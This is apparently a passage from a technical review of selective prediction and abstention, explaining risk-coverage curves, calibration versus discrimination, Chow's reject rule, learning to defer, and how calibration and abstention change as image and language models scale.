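# Why selective prediction and abstention lag accuracy as language models scale

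## What it means for a model to know when not to answer

In selective prediction, a model answers some questions and declines the rest, using a confidence score to decide which. In 1957, C. K. Chow studied when a character-reading machine should reject a character instead of guessing. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually decline by writing "I don't know", asking for a missing detail, or pointing out that the question rests on a mistake. Researchers call any response in which a model declines to give a definite answer an abstention.

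Language models become more accurate as they gain parameters (the adjustable values inside them) and are trained with more computation, but the evidence is mixed on whether they also get better at withholding answers that would be wrong. A pharmacist can work with a reference tool that answers 80% of questions correctly and declines the other 20%. A tool that answers every question and is right 90% of the time is more accurate, but if it doesn't flag its likely errors it is harder to use, because the pharmacist has to check every answer. Saying that a model "knows" when not to answer means that it can separate the questions it would get right from those it would get wrong, and implies nothing about inner awareness.

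### Not knowing, and nothing to know

Some questions have an answer that a model may or may not have absorbed in training. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) uses an obscure example: which American television station first showed the Canadian reality series *To Serve and Protect*. Other questions leave out information that anyone would need to answer them. In an example from *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a vet has prescribed a dog 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram, and the owner asks how much to give the dog without stating its weight.

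If the model lacks the television fact, it should decline in both cases, but for different reasons. *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (Kamath, Jia and Liang, 2020) distinguishes questions that no system or person could answer with the same information from those that only the particular model can't answer. A larger model has absorbed more facts, which leaves fewer questions of the second kind, but increasing its size doesn't supply the dog's weight.

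A question can lack an answer for reasons other than missing facts. Kirichenko and colleagues group their test questions into six kinds: matters nobody has settled, false premises, matters of opinion, missing context, unclear intent, and events more recent than the model's training data. The last kind differs from the others because the answer exists and a newer model may well have it. *Know Your Limits*, a survey of the field (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), also counts refusals on grounds of safety or values as abstention. Those refusals are a separate matter, because a model that won't explain how to make a nerve agent may know the answer, so its refusal doesn't show whether it can tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

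What should happen next also depends on why the model declined. As Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, the model should ask for clarification if the question is flawed, and use search or another tool if it lacks the knowledge to answer. If it says only "I don't know", the user has to work out which problem it is.

### Ten answers and a threshold

Suppose a model answers ten questions and assigns a confidence to each answer. We sort the answers from most to least confident, then mark each one right or wrong.

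| Rank | Confidence | Answer | Coverage down to this row | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | right | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 95% | right | 20% | 0% |
| 3 | 92% | wrong | 30% | 33% |
| 4 | 90% | right | 40% | 25% |
| 5 | 85% | right | 50% | 20% |
| 6 | 80% | right | 60% | 17% |
| 7 | 75% | wrong | 70% | 29% |
| 8 | 70% | right | 80% | 25% |
| 9 | 65% | wrong | 90% | 33% |
| 10 | 60% | wrong | 100% | 40% |

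Coverage is the share of questions the model answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Both depend on the confidence threshold below which the model abstains. For example, a model with no threshold might answer all ten questions in a set and get four wrong, for a risk of 40% at 100% coverage. A threshold of 75% keeps the seven most confident answers, two of them wrong, for a risk of 29% at 70% coverage. A threshold of 85% keeps five answers, one of them wrong, for a risk of 20% at 50% coverage.

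Plotting the last column of the table against the one before it gives the risk-coverage curve. The curve usually slopes upward because a model that answers more questions must include answers it is less confident in, though one confident mistake (row 3) is enough to cause a bump. The area under the curve, AURC, is the average selective risk over all coverage levels, so lower is better. For these ten answers it is about 0.22. Ranking all six correct answers first would give 0.11, and a random ordering would give 0.40 on average. AURC also falls when a model simply makes fewer mistakes, which complicates comparisons between models of different sizes.

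Users often care about a single point on the curve, the share of questions a model can answer without exceeding the error rate they can tolerate. Kamath and colleagues measured this for a question-answering model on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar material. At 80% accuracy, the model could answer 48% of the questions when its answers were ranked by its own probabilities. A small separate program, which they trained to predict the model's errors, raised that to 56% by ranking the same answers in a different order.

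### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence can be good in two quite different ways. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and actual frequency: of all the answers that carry 80% confidence, 80% should be right. The usual summary is expected calibration error, or ECE. Sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, with each bin weighted by its size:

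ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *N*) · |accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ|

where *n*ᵦ is the number of answers in bin *b*. Put the ten answers into two bins of five. The upper five have an average confidence of 92% and an accuracy of 80%, a gap of 12 points. The lower five average 70% and are right 40% of the time, a gap of 30 points. The ECE is therefore 21 points, or 0.21, and the model is overconfident throughout.

That number depends on the bins. Ten bins of equal width give 0.28 for the same answers. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) used ten bins with equal numbers of predictions, and many later papers use that scheme because bins with few answers give noisy estimates. ECE figures from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

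The other quality is discrimination, which is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. It is usually measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Random ranking gives 0.5 on average, and perfect ranking gives 1. The six right answers and four wrong ones make 24 pairs. The wrong answer in row 3 has two right answers above it, the one in row 7 has five, and the last two have six each. That makes 19 pairs in the correct order, so the AUROC is 19/24, or 0.79.

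Subtracting 12 points from each of the upper five confidences and 30 from each of the lower five corrects the overconfidence, and the ECE in the two-bin calculation drops from 0.21 to zero. The order of the answers hasn't changed, so the AUROC is still 0.79 and the risk at 50% coverage is still 20%. More generally, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) prove in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* that rescaling confidence without reordering it doesn't change the choice of which questions to answer.

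In an extreme example from Yona and colleagues, a model puts 60% confidence on every answer and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, but its AUROC is 0.5. Any threshold up to 60% lets every answer through and any higher threshold blocks them all, so no setting removes a wrong answer while keeping a right one. A model can also rank answers perfectly and be poorly calibrated. If it gives 90% to a wrong answer and 99% to a right one, it has ranked the pair correctly but is still badly overconfident. Users need calibration to know how far to trust a given answer, but deciding which answers to withhold depends on discrimination.

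Yona and colleagues report that published AUROC values for discrimination on realistic factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulate a model that is wrong 25% of the time and has an AUROC of 0.71. To bring its error rate down to 5%, the model must withhold 52% of its correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85 it must still withhold about 28%, and the share falls below 5% only at 0.95 or more. The exact figures come from one simulation, but they explain why developers hesitate to make their models cautious, since at ordinary levels of discrimination cautious models withhold many correct answers.

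### Scoring the decision to decline

Researchers measure abstention from what the model writes, which a confidence score doesn't capture. They give the model a mix of questions it should answer and questions it should decline, and count how often it declines each kind. Abstention recall is the share of the questions it should decline that the model does decline. Abstention precision is the share of its abstentions that were appropriate.

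Suppose a model is given 60 answerable questions and 40 unanswerable ones. On the answerable questions it gives 40 right answers and 15 wrong ones, and declines 5. On the unanswerable ones it declines 30 and answers 10. Abstention recall is 30 out of 40, or 75%, and precision is 30 out of 35, or 86%. Kirichenko and colleagues calculate recall this way. Wen and colleagues also include the 15 wrong answers in the denominator, because they reason that the model should have declined those questions too, which lowers recall to 30 out of 55, or 55%. Under both methods, declining the 5 answerable questions lowers precision, even if the model was right to decline them because it would have answered them wrongly.

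Ren and colleagues avoided this by scoring the two reasons for declining separately. They asked 18 models to answer each question, say it was flawed, or say it was beyond them. They then gave each kind of abstention an F1 score, which combines precision and recall. On questions that demand knowledge, Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 72 at recognising flawed questions and 29 at recognising its own limits, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored 74 and 67. Yet Gemini answered 32% of the answerable questions correctly and Claude only 8%. These models are no longer the newest, but the comparison shows that a more accurate model can be worse at recognising its own limits.

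*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) tested whether one confidence score could serve for both kinds of abstention, using five open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. The confidence implied by a model's word probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.84. For separating answerable from unanswerable questions, the AUROC was only 0.54 to 0.67, and it was no higher in the larger models. A simple classifier applied to the models' internal activations reached 0.97 or better on this second task, which appears to prove that the models detect unanswerable questions but don't use that information when they respond.

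Wagner's own checks weaken that interpretation. A classifier using only which words appeared in each question reached 0.87, because the unanswerable questions in that test set tend to be about different topics. On real questions from Reddit, some with a false premise and some without, word probabilities did little better than chance (0.50 to 0.58), and the internal classifiers fell to between 0.69 and 0.78. So there is a moderate internal signal, but it is mostly absent from ordinary confidence scores. A model with excellent discrimination on answerable questions may still give a confident number when asked about the dog's dose.

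### Where the decision is made

Developers build a language model in two stages. Pretraining teaches it to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Post-training turns it into a usable assistant using examples of good responses, people's preferences between responses, and rewards for answers that a program can check.

A model can learn when to decline a question, or a separate mechanism can withhold its weaker answers. The first approach is abstention training, a form of post-training. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls the second selective answering. The model always produces an answer, which is blocked if a separate confidence score falls below a threshold. Adjusting that threshold traces a whole risk-coverage curve, whereas a model with abstention training has one typical rate of answering and so gives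 a single point on the same graph.

A single score can therefore mislead. Zhang and colleagues imagine a cautious model that answers only 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and a bold model that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. Across all questions, the cautious model gives far fewer wrong answers (0.05% against 8%) but also far fewer right ones (about 5% against 72%). Neither figure shows which model is better at choosing what to answer, because the bold model might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about. A fair comparison measures both models' risk at the same coverage.

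### Three things "lag" can mean

Saying that abstention lags accuracy can mean that larger models' confidence is no better than smaller models' at ranking correct answers above wrong ones. *Also Small Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (2026) reports this pattern across five model configurations and three sets of questions, with accuracy rising with parameter count while a rank-based measure of confidence stayed in a narrow band. Yona and colleagues make a similar argument about factual questions, that most progress has come from expanding what models know and little from improving their ability to distinguish what they know from what they don't. *BAS* (2026), however, found that larger models were generally both more accurate and more reliable in their confidence. Even if ranking doesn't improve, a larger model can still be a better product, because if it makes fewer mistakes,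 fewer will pass the confidence threshold.

A different claim, about behaviour, is that larger models are no better at declining to answer when they should. Kirichenko and colleagues compared versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and found that size had almost no effect on abstention recall. This could be true even if ranking improved with size, because a model can have a useful confidence signal and still answer every question. Conversely, a developer could train a large model to say "I don't know" more often without making it better at picking the right moments.

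The mildest version of the claim is that both abilities improve, but more slowly than accuracy. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence. It tested 15 models as agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps with tools such as a web browser. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose substantially, while overall reliability rose only a little. Calibration improved noticeably in the recent models. Discrimination improved on simulated customer-service tasks but not on a test of general assistance, where some of the newest models did worse than their predecessors. However, the study tracks improvement by release date, and newer models differ from older ones in training data and post-training as well as size, so the trend can't by itself show what size contributes.

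## The reject option, from Chow's rule to deep classifiers

The theory of when to decline began with classifiers, programs that assign each input to one item on a fixed list, such as the ten digits. The reject option lets a classifier decline to choose, and Chow worked out the best way to use it in papers published in 1957 and 1970.

### Chow's rule

Put a price on each outcome. A right answer costs nothing, an error costs 1, and declining costs *d*, somewhere between 0 and 1. Suppose a scanner takes a smudged character for a 7 and has probability *p* of being right. Printing the 7 has an expected cost of 1 − *p*, while declining costs *d* for certain. The scanner should therefore answer only when

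1 − *p* ≤ *d*, or equivalently *p* ≥ 1 − *d*.

If a wrong answer carries a loss of 1 and declining carries a loss of *d* = 0.2, the classifier should answer only if it has at least an 80% chance of being right. At 90%, answering has an expected loss of 0.1, half the loss from declining. At 70%, the expected loss is 0.3, so the classifier should decline. The losses on separate characters add up, so choosing the option with the lower expected loss for each character gives the lowest expected total of any rule.

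The threshold depends only on *d*, the penalty for declining divided by the penalty for an error. If a hospital thinks a missed tumour is fifty times as bad as an unnecessary referral to a specialist, then *d* is 0.02 and the threshold is 98%. When a classifier chooses among ten digits, the most likely one always has a probability of at least 10%, so the rule never declines once *d* reaches 0.9.

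The ten answers in the previous section show what happens when the model's probabilities are wrong. At *d* = 0.2, the rule accepts the first six answers, one of which is wrong, and declines the other four, for a total loss of 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8. That is less than the loss from answering everything (4) or declining everything (2). But the model was overconfident, so its stated confidences implied a loss of only 1.4. Chow's rule needs the true probability that each answer is right, so setting a threshold from losses requires calibration as well as a good ranking.

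Chow's 1970 paper traced how the trade-off between errors and refusals changes with the rejection threshold *d*. Inputs at the threshold have an error probability of *d*. At *d* = 0.2, refusing another 1% of inputs therefore removes errors on 0.2% of inputs and correct answers on the other 0.8%. The trade-off worsens as the threshold falls, and at *d* = 0.02 the classifier loses 49 correct answers for each error it avoids.

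### A threshold with a guarantee

Prices are often hard to name. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of an autopilot that hands control back to the driver: what does one unnecessary handover cost, compared with one mistake at speed? El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-Free Selective Classification*, had offered a formulation without prices. It treats a selective classifier as a pair of functions, *f*, which gives an answer, and *g*, which equals 1 to release the answer and 0 to decline. In these terms, the two quantities from the previous section are

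coverage = E[*g*(*x*)]

selective risk = E[ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*) · *g*(*x*)] / E[*g*(*x*)]

where E is the average over inputs *x* with true labels *y*, and ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The user fixes either coverage or risk and looks for the best achievable value of the other.

El-Yaniv and Wiener studied an idealised case in which the labels contain no mistakes and one of the candidate classifiers is perfect. In this case, a system that answers only when all the candidates that fit the training data give the same label never errs, because the perfect classifier is always one of them. Deep neural networks have no such guarantee, so Geifman and El-Yaniv looked for a statistical one.

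Their method starts from a trained network and needs a confidence score. The simplest score is softmax response. The last layer of a classifier usually applies the softmax function, which turns raw scores (logits) into positive numbers that add up to 1, and softmax response is the largest of these. The user also supplies a target risk, a set of *m* labelled examples that the network hasn't trained on, and a small tolerated probability δ that the guarantee fails.

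1. Sort the examples by confidence and try a threshold in the middle.
2. Count the errors among the examples above the threshold, and compute the highest true error rate *b* that is still compatible with so few errors.
3. If *b* is below the target, lower the threshold to accept more inputs. Otherwise raise it.
4. Repeat, halving the range each time, for about log₂ *m* rounds.

The bound in step 2 comes from the binomial distribution. If 1,000 accepted examples contain no errors, *b* solves (1 − *b*)¹⁰⁰⁰ = δ, which gives 0.7% for δ = 0.001. Trying several thresholds makes it more likely that one looks good by chance, so the method divides δ by the number of rounds. With 5,000 examples and 13 rounds, the same 1,000 error-free acceptances give a looser bound of 0.9%.

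Geifman and El-Yaniv tested this on photographs, with δ = 0.001 throughout. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, their network was wrong 6.5% of the time when it classified every picture. With a target error rate of 1%, it answered 79% of the test pictures and was wrong on 0.92% of those. On ImageNet, a harder dataset with a thousand categories, they compared VGG-16 with the more accurate ResNet-50.

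| Target error on ImageNet | Coverage, VGG-16 | Coverage, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 23% | 26% |
| 5% | 43% | 49% |
| 10% | 60% | 65% |
| 20% | 82% | 87% |

ResNet-50 answers 3 to 6 percentage points more of the inputs at every target error rate. This gain is useful in practice, but it doesn't show that ResNet-50 is better at detecting its own errors, because a network that makes fewer errors can accept more inputs before it reaches the target.

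The guarantee has limits. It assumes that future inputs come from the same source as the labelled examples, and it covers the average over accepted inputs, so one kind of picture may do much worse than the rest. Nor does it improve the confidence score. A poor ranking still gets a valid guarantee, but at low coverage. (Conformal prediction, a related family of methods that a later section takes up, has similar assumptions.)

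The choice of confidence score matters a lot. Geifman and El-Yaniv compared softmax response with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network many times with random parts switched off and measures how much the output varies. The two performed almost identically on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet at 60% coverage, softmax response had an error rate of 10% and Monte Carlo dropout had one over 20%.

### Learning to reject

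Adding a threshold after training doesn't change the network, which was trained to predict as accurately as possible on every input. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019) argued in *SelectiveNet* that this is wasteful. If students may choose five of ten exam questions, a student who prepares only the five easiest topics should do better than one who prepares all ten. They therefore built a network that learns to answer and to decline at the same time.

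SelectiveNet has a shared body and three outputs, or heads. The prediction head gives the answer, and the selection head gives a number between 0 and 1 that decides whether to release it. The auxiliary head also predicts the label, but only during training. The network minimises

α · [selective risk + λ · max(0, *c* − coverage)²] + (1 − α) · (auxiliary loss)

where *c* is the coverage the user wants. The squared term penalises the network for answering less than that, and without it the network could lower its risk by declining nearly everything. The auxiliary loss counts every training example equally. Without it, the network would settle early on whichever examples happened to look easy, before it had learned useful features, and would neglect the rest. Geifman and El-Yaniv set α to 0.5 and λ to 32, and trained a separate network for each level of coverage.

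On CIFAR-10 at 80% coverage, SelectiveNet misclassified 0.86% of the images it answered, compared with 1.05% for softmax response on an ordinary network. At 70% coverage, the error rates were 0.32% and 0.42%. SelectiveNet made about a fifth fewer errors at 80% coverage, but this amounts to only about 15 fewer mistakes on the 8,000 test images answered.

Some later designs added "abstain" to the list of categories the network can choose. Deep Gamblers does this, according to *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss* (2026). *Self-Adaptive Training* (2020) does too, and also uses the network's own predictions to adjust the labels during training. On CIFAR-10 at 90% coverage, Self-Adaptive Training had an error of 1.93%, against 2.19% for Deep Gamblers, 2.43% for SelectiveNet and 2.89% for softmax response.

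In *Towards Better Selective Classification* (2022), Feng and colleagues traced these improvements to better classifiers rather than to progress in learning when to decline. A network trained in one of these ways might have a lower selective risk because its selection head picks better, or because the unusual training improved the classifier itself. To separate the two explanations, they kept the trained networks but ignored the learned selection mechanism and ranked the answers by softmax response. The error went down, which showed that the classifier's own scores were better for selecting answers than the mechanism trained to do it.

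The CIFAR-10 figures partly fit this account. When neither network could decline, the one with self-adaptive training made 11% fewer errors than the ordinary one (6.05% against 6.79%). At 90% coverage it made 33% fewer, so the training also improved how well the network ranked its answers by confidence. Feng and colleagues' swap suggests that this improvement is in the ordinary class scores, so a simple threshold can use it without a special output for declining.

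A later comparison, *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024), found little advantage of any kind. On one of its datasets, at 90% coverage, softmax response on an ordinary network had an error of 6.4%, compared with 6.6% for Deep Gamblers, 7.1% for SelectiveNet and 7.3% for self-adaptive training, each give or take 0.5 points. Ranking the self-adaptive network's answers by softmax response reduced its error to 6.7%. These differences are too small to rank the methods, but they don't support the idea that rejection needs specialized methods. Zhang and colleagues have since reached a similar conclusion about language models.

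### When somebody else can answer

Chow's price *d* is the same for every input. In practice a declined question usually goes to a person or to another model, and these make mistakes too. Learning to defer is the version of the problem that takes this into account. Let *e*(*x*) be the probability that the alternative gets input *x* wrong, and let *k* be the price of asking. The system should hand over the input when

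*e*(*x*) + *k* < 1 − *p*(*x*).

Chow's rule is the special case in which the left side is a constant. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of reading a scan correctly, and asking a radiologist costs 0.05. If the radiologist errs on 10% of such scans, handing the scan over has an expected cost of 0.15, compared with 0.3 if the model answers. If the radiologist errs on 40% of such scans, handing it over has an expected cost of 0.45, so the model should answer. The model's confidence is the same in both cases, so no threshold on it can get both right.

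*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) gives an objective that jointly trains a model to answer and to decide when to defer to an expert, so that the model can concentrate on the inputs the expert gets wrong. The case for joint training is clearer here than with plain rejection, because the classifier's own scores contain no information about where the expert makes mistakes.

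### The first evidence about size

By 2017 image networks had grown much deeper and more accurate, but their confidence had become less trustworthy. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues compared a five-layer network of a 1990s design with a 110-layer one on CIFAR-100, the hundred-category version of CIFAR-10, in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). The old network's confidence roughly matched its accuracy, while the new one's was far too high. Within a single family of networks, adding depth or width lowered the error rate but worsened calibration. They attributed the worse calibration to training that continues after a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, when it can reduce its loss further only by pushing its probabilities towards 1.

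The common belief that bigger networks are more overconfident comes from this finding, which concerns calibration. Guo and colleagues also found a simple fix, temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by a single number chosen on held-out data. Since one number can mostly correct the error, the problem is mainly in the scale of the confidences, and it is weak evidence about whether larger networks had become worse at ordering their answers.

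This pattern did not last. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) found in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that the newest image models were among the best calibrated, especially those without convolutions, the small sliding filters that earlier image networks relied on. Calibration still tended to worsen with size, but less than in older designs. Size and the amount of pretraining didn't fully explain the differences between model families, and the researchers concluded that architecture was a major factor.

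Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) compared 523 ImageNet classifiers on ranking and coverage. Networks trained by distillation, in which one network learns to imitate the outputs of another, gave consistently better uncertainty estimates than networks with ordinary training or with pretraining on a larger dataset. Certain vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, did best, and one reached 99% accuracy at 47% coverage. EfficientNet-V2-XL, a large and accurate convolutional network, couldn't reach 99% at any coverage, so some of its errors must have been among its most confident answers. Because the study used existing networks that differed in design, data and training all at once, it is better evidence that training method matters than it is about the effect of size alone.

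### The gap below the oracle curve

Since accuracy alone improves a risk-coverage curve, a fair comparison across sizes needs a standard that takes accuracy into account. Rabanser and Papernot provide one. They ask how well a model could do if it kept its present answers but ordered them perfectly. If it answers a share *a* of all questions correctly, its best possible accuracy at coverage *c* is

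1 when *c* ≤ *a*, and *a*/*c* when *c* > *a*.

Rabanser (2025) gives the reasoning in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with accuracy *a* = 0.8. A perfect ordering puts the 800 right answers first, so the model makes no errors up to 80% coverage. At 90% coverage it must release 900 answers, of which at most 800 are right, so its accuracy can be at most 800/900, or 0.889. The oracle curve gives this ceiling at every coverage level, and the selective classification gap is the ceiling minus the model's actual accuracy at the same coverage. For the ten answers in the previous section, the oracle's accuracy at 50% coverage is 1 and the model's is 0.8, so the gap is 0.2. The average gap over all coverage levels is 0.11.

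Rabanser and Papernot prove that the measured gap can't exceed the sum of five terms.

| Term | Where it comes from | Does more capacity shrink it? |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes noise | Inputs that don't settle their own label, such as a blurred picture over which people disagree | No |
| Approximation error | The model falls short of the best possible predictor on the inputs it answers | Yes |
| Ranking error | The model answers the wrong selection of inputs | Not necessarily |
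| Statistical noise | The test sample is finite | No, but a larger sample does |
| Miscellaneous slack | Imperfect training, or new data that differ from the training data | Not by itself |

Ranking error at coverage *c* is the model's average true chance of being right on the inputs a perfect ordering would accept, minus the same average on the inputs it actually accepts. It depends on which inputs the confidence score ranks first, and a model can become much more accurate without changing which inputs those are.

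Suppose a larger model corrects the two wrong answers at the bottom of the list of ten, where confidence was lowest, and changes nothing else. Accuracy rises from 60% to 80%. The confident mistakes in rows 3 and 7 remain, so the ranking error persists and risk at 50% coverage stays at 20%. AUROC falls from 0.79 to 0.44, slightly worse than chance, because the remaining errors are the ones with high confidence. The average gap grows from 0.11 to 0.16.

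Real networks needn't behave like this. Rabanser and Papernot point out that when confidence is the largest softmax value, a model that estimates the probabilities better will tend to rank better too, so capacity often helps with both, though it doesn't have to.

### Why rescaling doesn't help

Rabanser and Papernot proved (see the previous section) that rescaling confidence scores without reordering them can't narrow the gap. At every level of coverage, the model still answers the same inputs and so makes the same mistakes.

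Temperature scaling preserves the order of the logits within each input but not always the order of confidence between inputs. In an example from Rabanser and Papernot, two inputs have logits of (−2, −3, −3) and (0, −0.1, −3). Softmax gives the first a confidence of 0.576 and the second 0.512. After the logits are divided by a temperature of 3, the confidences are 0.411 and 0.428, so the second input now ranks higher. This can happen only with three or more categories, and Rabanser and Papernot argue that it is rare. It explains how temperature scaling could sometimes improve selective prediction a little, as Galil and colleagues found. Sorting confidences into bins and giving each bin one value can make selective prediction worse, because it creates ties and the choice among tied inputs is random.

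To close the gap, a method has to use information that the original score left out. One way is to train several networks from different starting points and average their outputs, so that disagreement among them lowers the confidence. Rabanser compared this kind of ensemble with three other scores on CIFAR-100. Each cell gives the average gap followed by the ECE.

| Confidence score | Small network | ResNet-18 | WideResNet-50 |
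|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax response | 0.086 / 0.142 | 0.033 / 0.052 | 0.031 / 0.066 |
| With temperature scaling | 0.085 / 0.008 | 0.033 / 0.045 | 0.032 / 0.050 |
| Self-adaptive training | 0.081 / 0.116 | 0.028 / 0.034 | 0.028 / 0.046 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.065 / 0.019 | 0.026 / 0.026 | 0.026 / 0.030 |

On the small network, temperature scaling removed nearly all of the calibration error but changed the gap by only 0.001. The ensemble cut the gap by a quarter, though some of that may come from higher accuracy, which averaging several networks usually brings. Going from the small network to ResNet-18 more than halved the gap. Going from ResNet-18 to the much larger WideResNet-50 barely changed it, and calibration got slightly worse.

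Rabanser and Papernot also tested whether the networks contained information about their errors that was missing from their confidence scores. They trained a small second network on the internal features of a ResNet-18 to predict which of its answers were wrong. They prove that if the second network predicts errors no better than the first one's confidence does, the ranking error must be small. On CIFAR-10, the second network had almost no advantage. On CIFAR-100 and on photographs of 196 car models, it clearly beat softmax response, with or without temperature scaling, but improved little on the ensembles. So on the harder tasks, the ordinary confidence score missed usable information, as it did in Kamath and colleagues' question-answering model.

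Unfamiliar data increased the gap by more than any choice of score reduced it. In Rabanser's results on CIFAR-10, the average gap was 0.004 on clean images and 0.106 on images with the heaviest blur, noise and other corruption.

### A first look at language models

Rabanser and Papernot ran a smaller set of experiments on Gemma 3, a family of open language models from Google. They used multiple-choice questions and took the probability of the answer's first token (a piece of text) as the confidence score. Temperature scaling again improved calibration without reducing the gap, and an ensemble of five fine-tuned copies improved both. The average gap fell between the 4-billion and 12-billion-parameter versions, from 0.114 to 0.091 on ARC-Challenge, a test of school science, and from 0.107 to 0.082 on MMLU, which covers dozens of academic subjects. They conclude that greater capacity reduces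 the gap, as it did for images.

A more accurate model has less room for a gap between its accuracy-coverage curve and the oracle curve. If a model with accuracy *a* ranked its answers at random, its accuracy would be *a* at every coverage, and its average distance from the oracle curve would be *a* · ln(1/*a*). This distance falls as accuracy rises above 37%. Dividing each measured gap by it shows what fraction of the chance-level gap remains.

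| Test | Parameters | Accuracy | Average gap | Gap with random order | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 billion | 56.2% | 0.114 | 0.324 | 35% |
| ARC-Challenge | 12 billion | 68.9% | 0.091 | 0.257 | 35% |
| MMLU | 4 billion | 59.6% | 0.107 | 0.308 | 35% |
| MMLU | 12 billion | 74.5% | 0.082 | 0.219 | 37% |

On this measure, the larger model ranks its answers no better than the smaller one. Tripling the parameters added 13 to 15 points of accuracy, and the gap shrank by about as much as expected from the accuracy gain alone. Two models from one family can't establish a trend, and a different confidence score might give a different result.

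The gap depended much more on the kind of question than on the size of the model. When Rabanser and Papernot sorted the MMLU questions by how much people and language models agreed on the answers, the smaller Gemma's gap was 0.018 on the easiest quarter and 0.316 on the noisiest. A random order can't produce an average gap above 0.368, whatever the model's accuracy, so on the noisiest questions the model's confidence was little or no help in deciding which answers to withhold.

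## Early language models grew better calibrated with size, 2020 to 2022

Between 2020 and 2022, larger language models were found to be both more accurate and better calibrated. There had been reason to expect worse calibration, because Guo and colleagues had found that the image networks of 2017 became more overconfident as they grew, and language models were soon far larger than those networks. The new results suggested that greater size alone would make a model's confidence trustworthy. Later evidence showed that the trend depended on the kind of confidence researchers measured and on whether the model had gone through post-training.

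### A larger T5 was better calibrated

Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, studied T5, a Google model that learned to fill in missing pieces of web text, and UnifiedQA, a version of T5 trained further to answer questions. For each multiple-choice question, they divided the probability the model gave to the full text of each option by the total for all the options, so that the confidences added up to 1.

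| Model | Parameters | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy, harder test | ECE, harder test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 3 billion | 31.3% | 0.231 | 26.8% | 0.248 |
| T5 | 11 billion | 35.9% | 0.206 | 27.4% | 0.235 |
| UnifiedQA | 3 billion | 76.9% | 0.095 | 43.7% | 0.222 |
| UnifiedQA | 11 billion | 81.6% | 0.067 | 47.9% | 0.175 |

The larger model did better on both measures in every comparison. Jiang and colleagues noted that this contradicted the image result. They suggested that a large image network soon learns all it can from a small set of pictures, while a language model has so much text to learn from that extra capacity goes into modelling the text and memorising facts. They didn't test this explanation, and a comparison of two sizes is weak evidence of a trend.

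They found that the models were poorly calibrated overall. Most confidences were close to 0 or 1, including many on wrong answers. When asked which process produces oxygen and sugar, T5 put nearly all its probability on respiration and almost none on photosynthesis, the correct answer.

Part of the larger model's advantage also came from the scale of its confidences, which is easy to correct. After extra training to improve calibration and then temperature scaling, UnifiedQA's ECE on the harder test was lower with 3 billion parameters (0.075) than with 11 billion (0.098). On the easier test, the larger model still had the lower ECE, at 0.036 against 0.049.

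### One letter per answer

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tested four models with 0.8, 3, 12 and 52 billion parameters. Nearly all their experiments used models with no post-training. They began with the multiple-choice tasks in BIG-Bench, a large and varied collection of tests built by many research groups.

By default, BIG-Bench makes the model write out the option it chooses. This splits the probability of a single answer between different wordings, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". Kadavath and colleagues avoided this by labelling the options (A), (B) and (C), so the model only had to give a letter. Calibration was better with letters, and better still with five solved examples in the prompt.

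In this format, calibration improved with size in almost every case. The BIG-Bench collaboration had already seen the same trend across a wide range of models. The 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated even on logic puzzles it did poorly on and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Accuracy and calibration were not noticeably correlated across the BIG-Bench tasks, so a model could do poorly on a subject and still assign sensible probabilities to its answers.

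When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy fell sharply and calibration got much worse. Even the largest model chose the new option too rarely, and showing it 20 examples didn't help. Comparing listed answers is evidently easier than judging that all of them are wrong, and the second task is closer to abstention.

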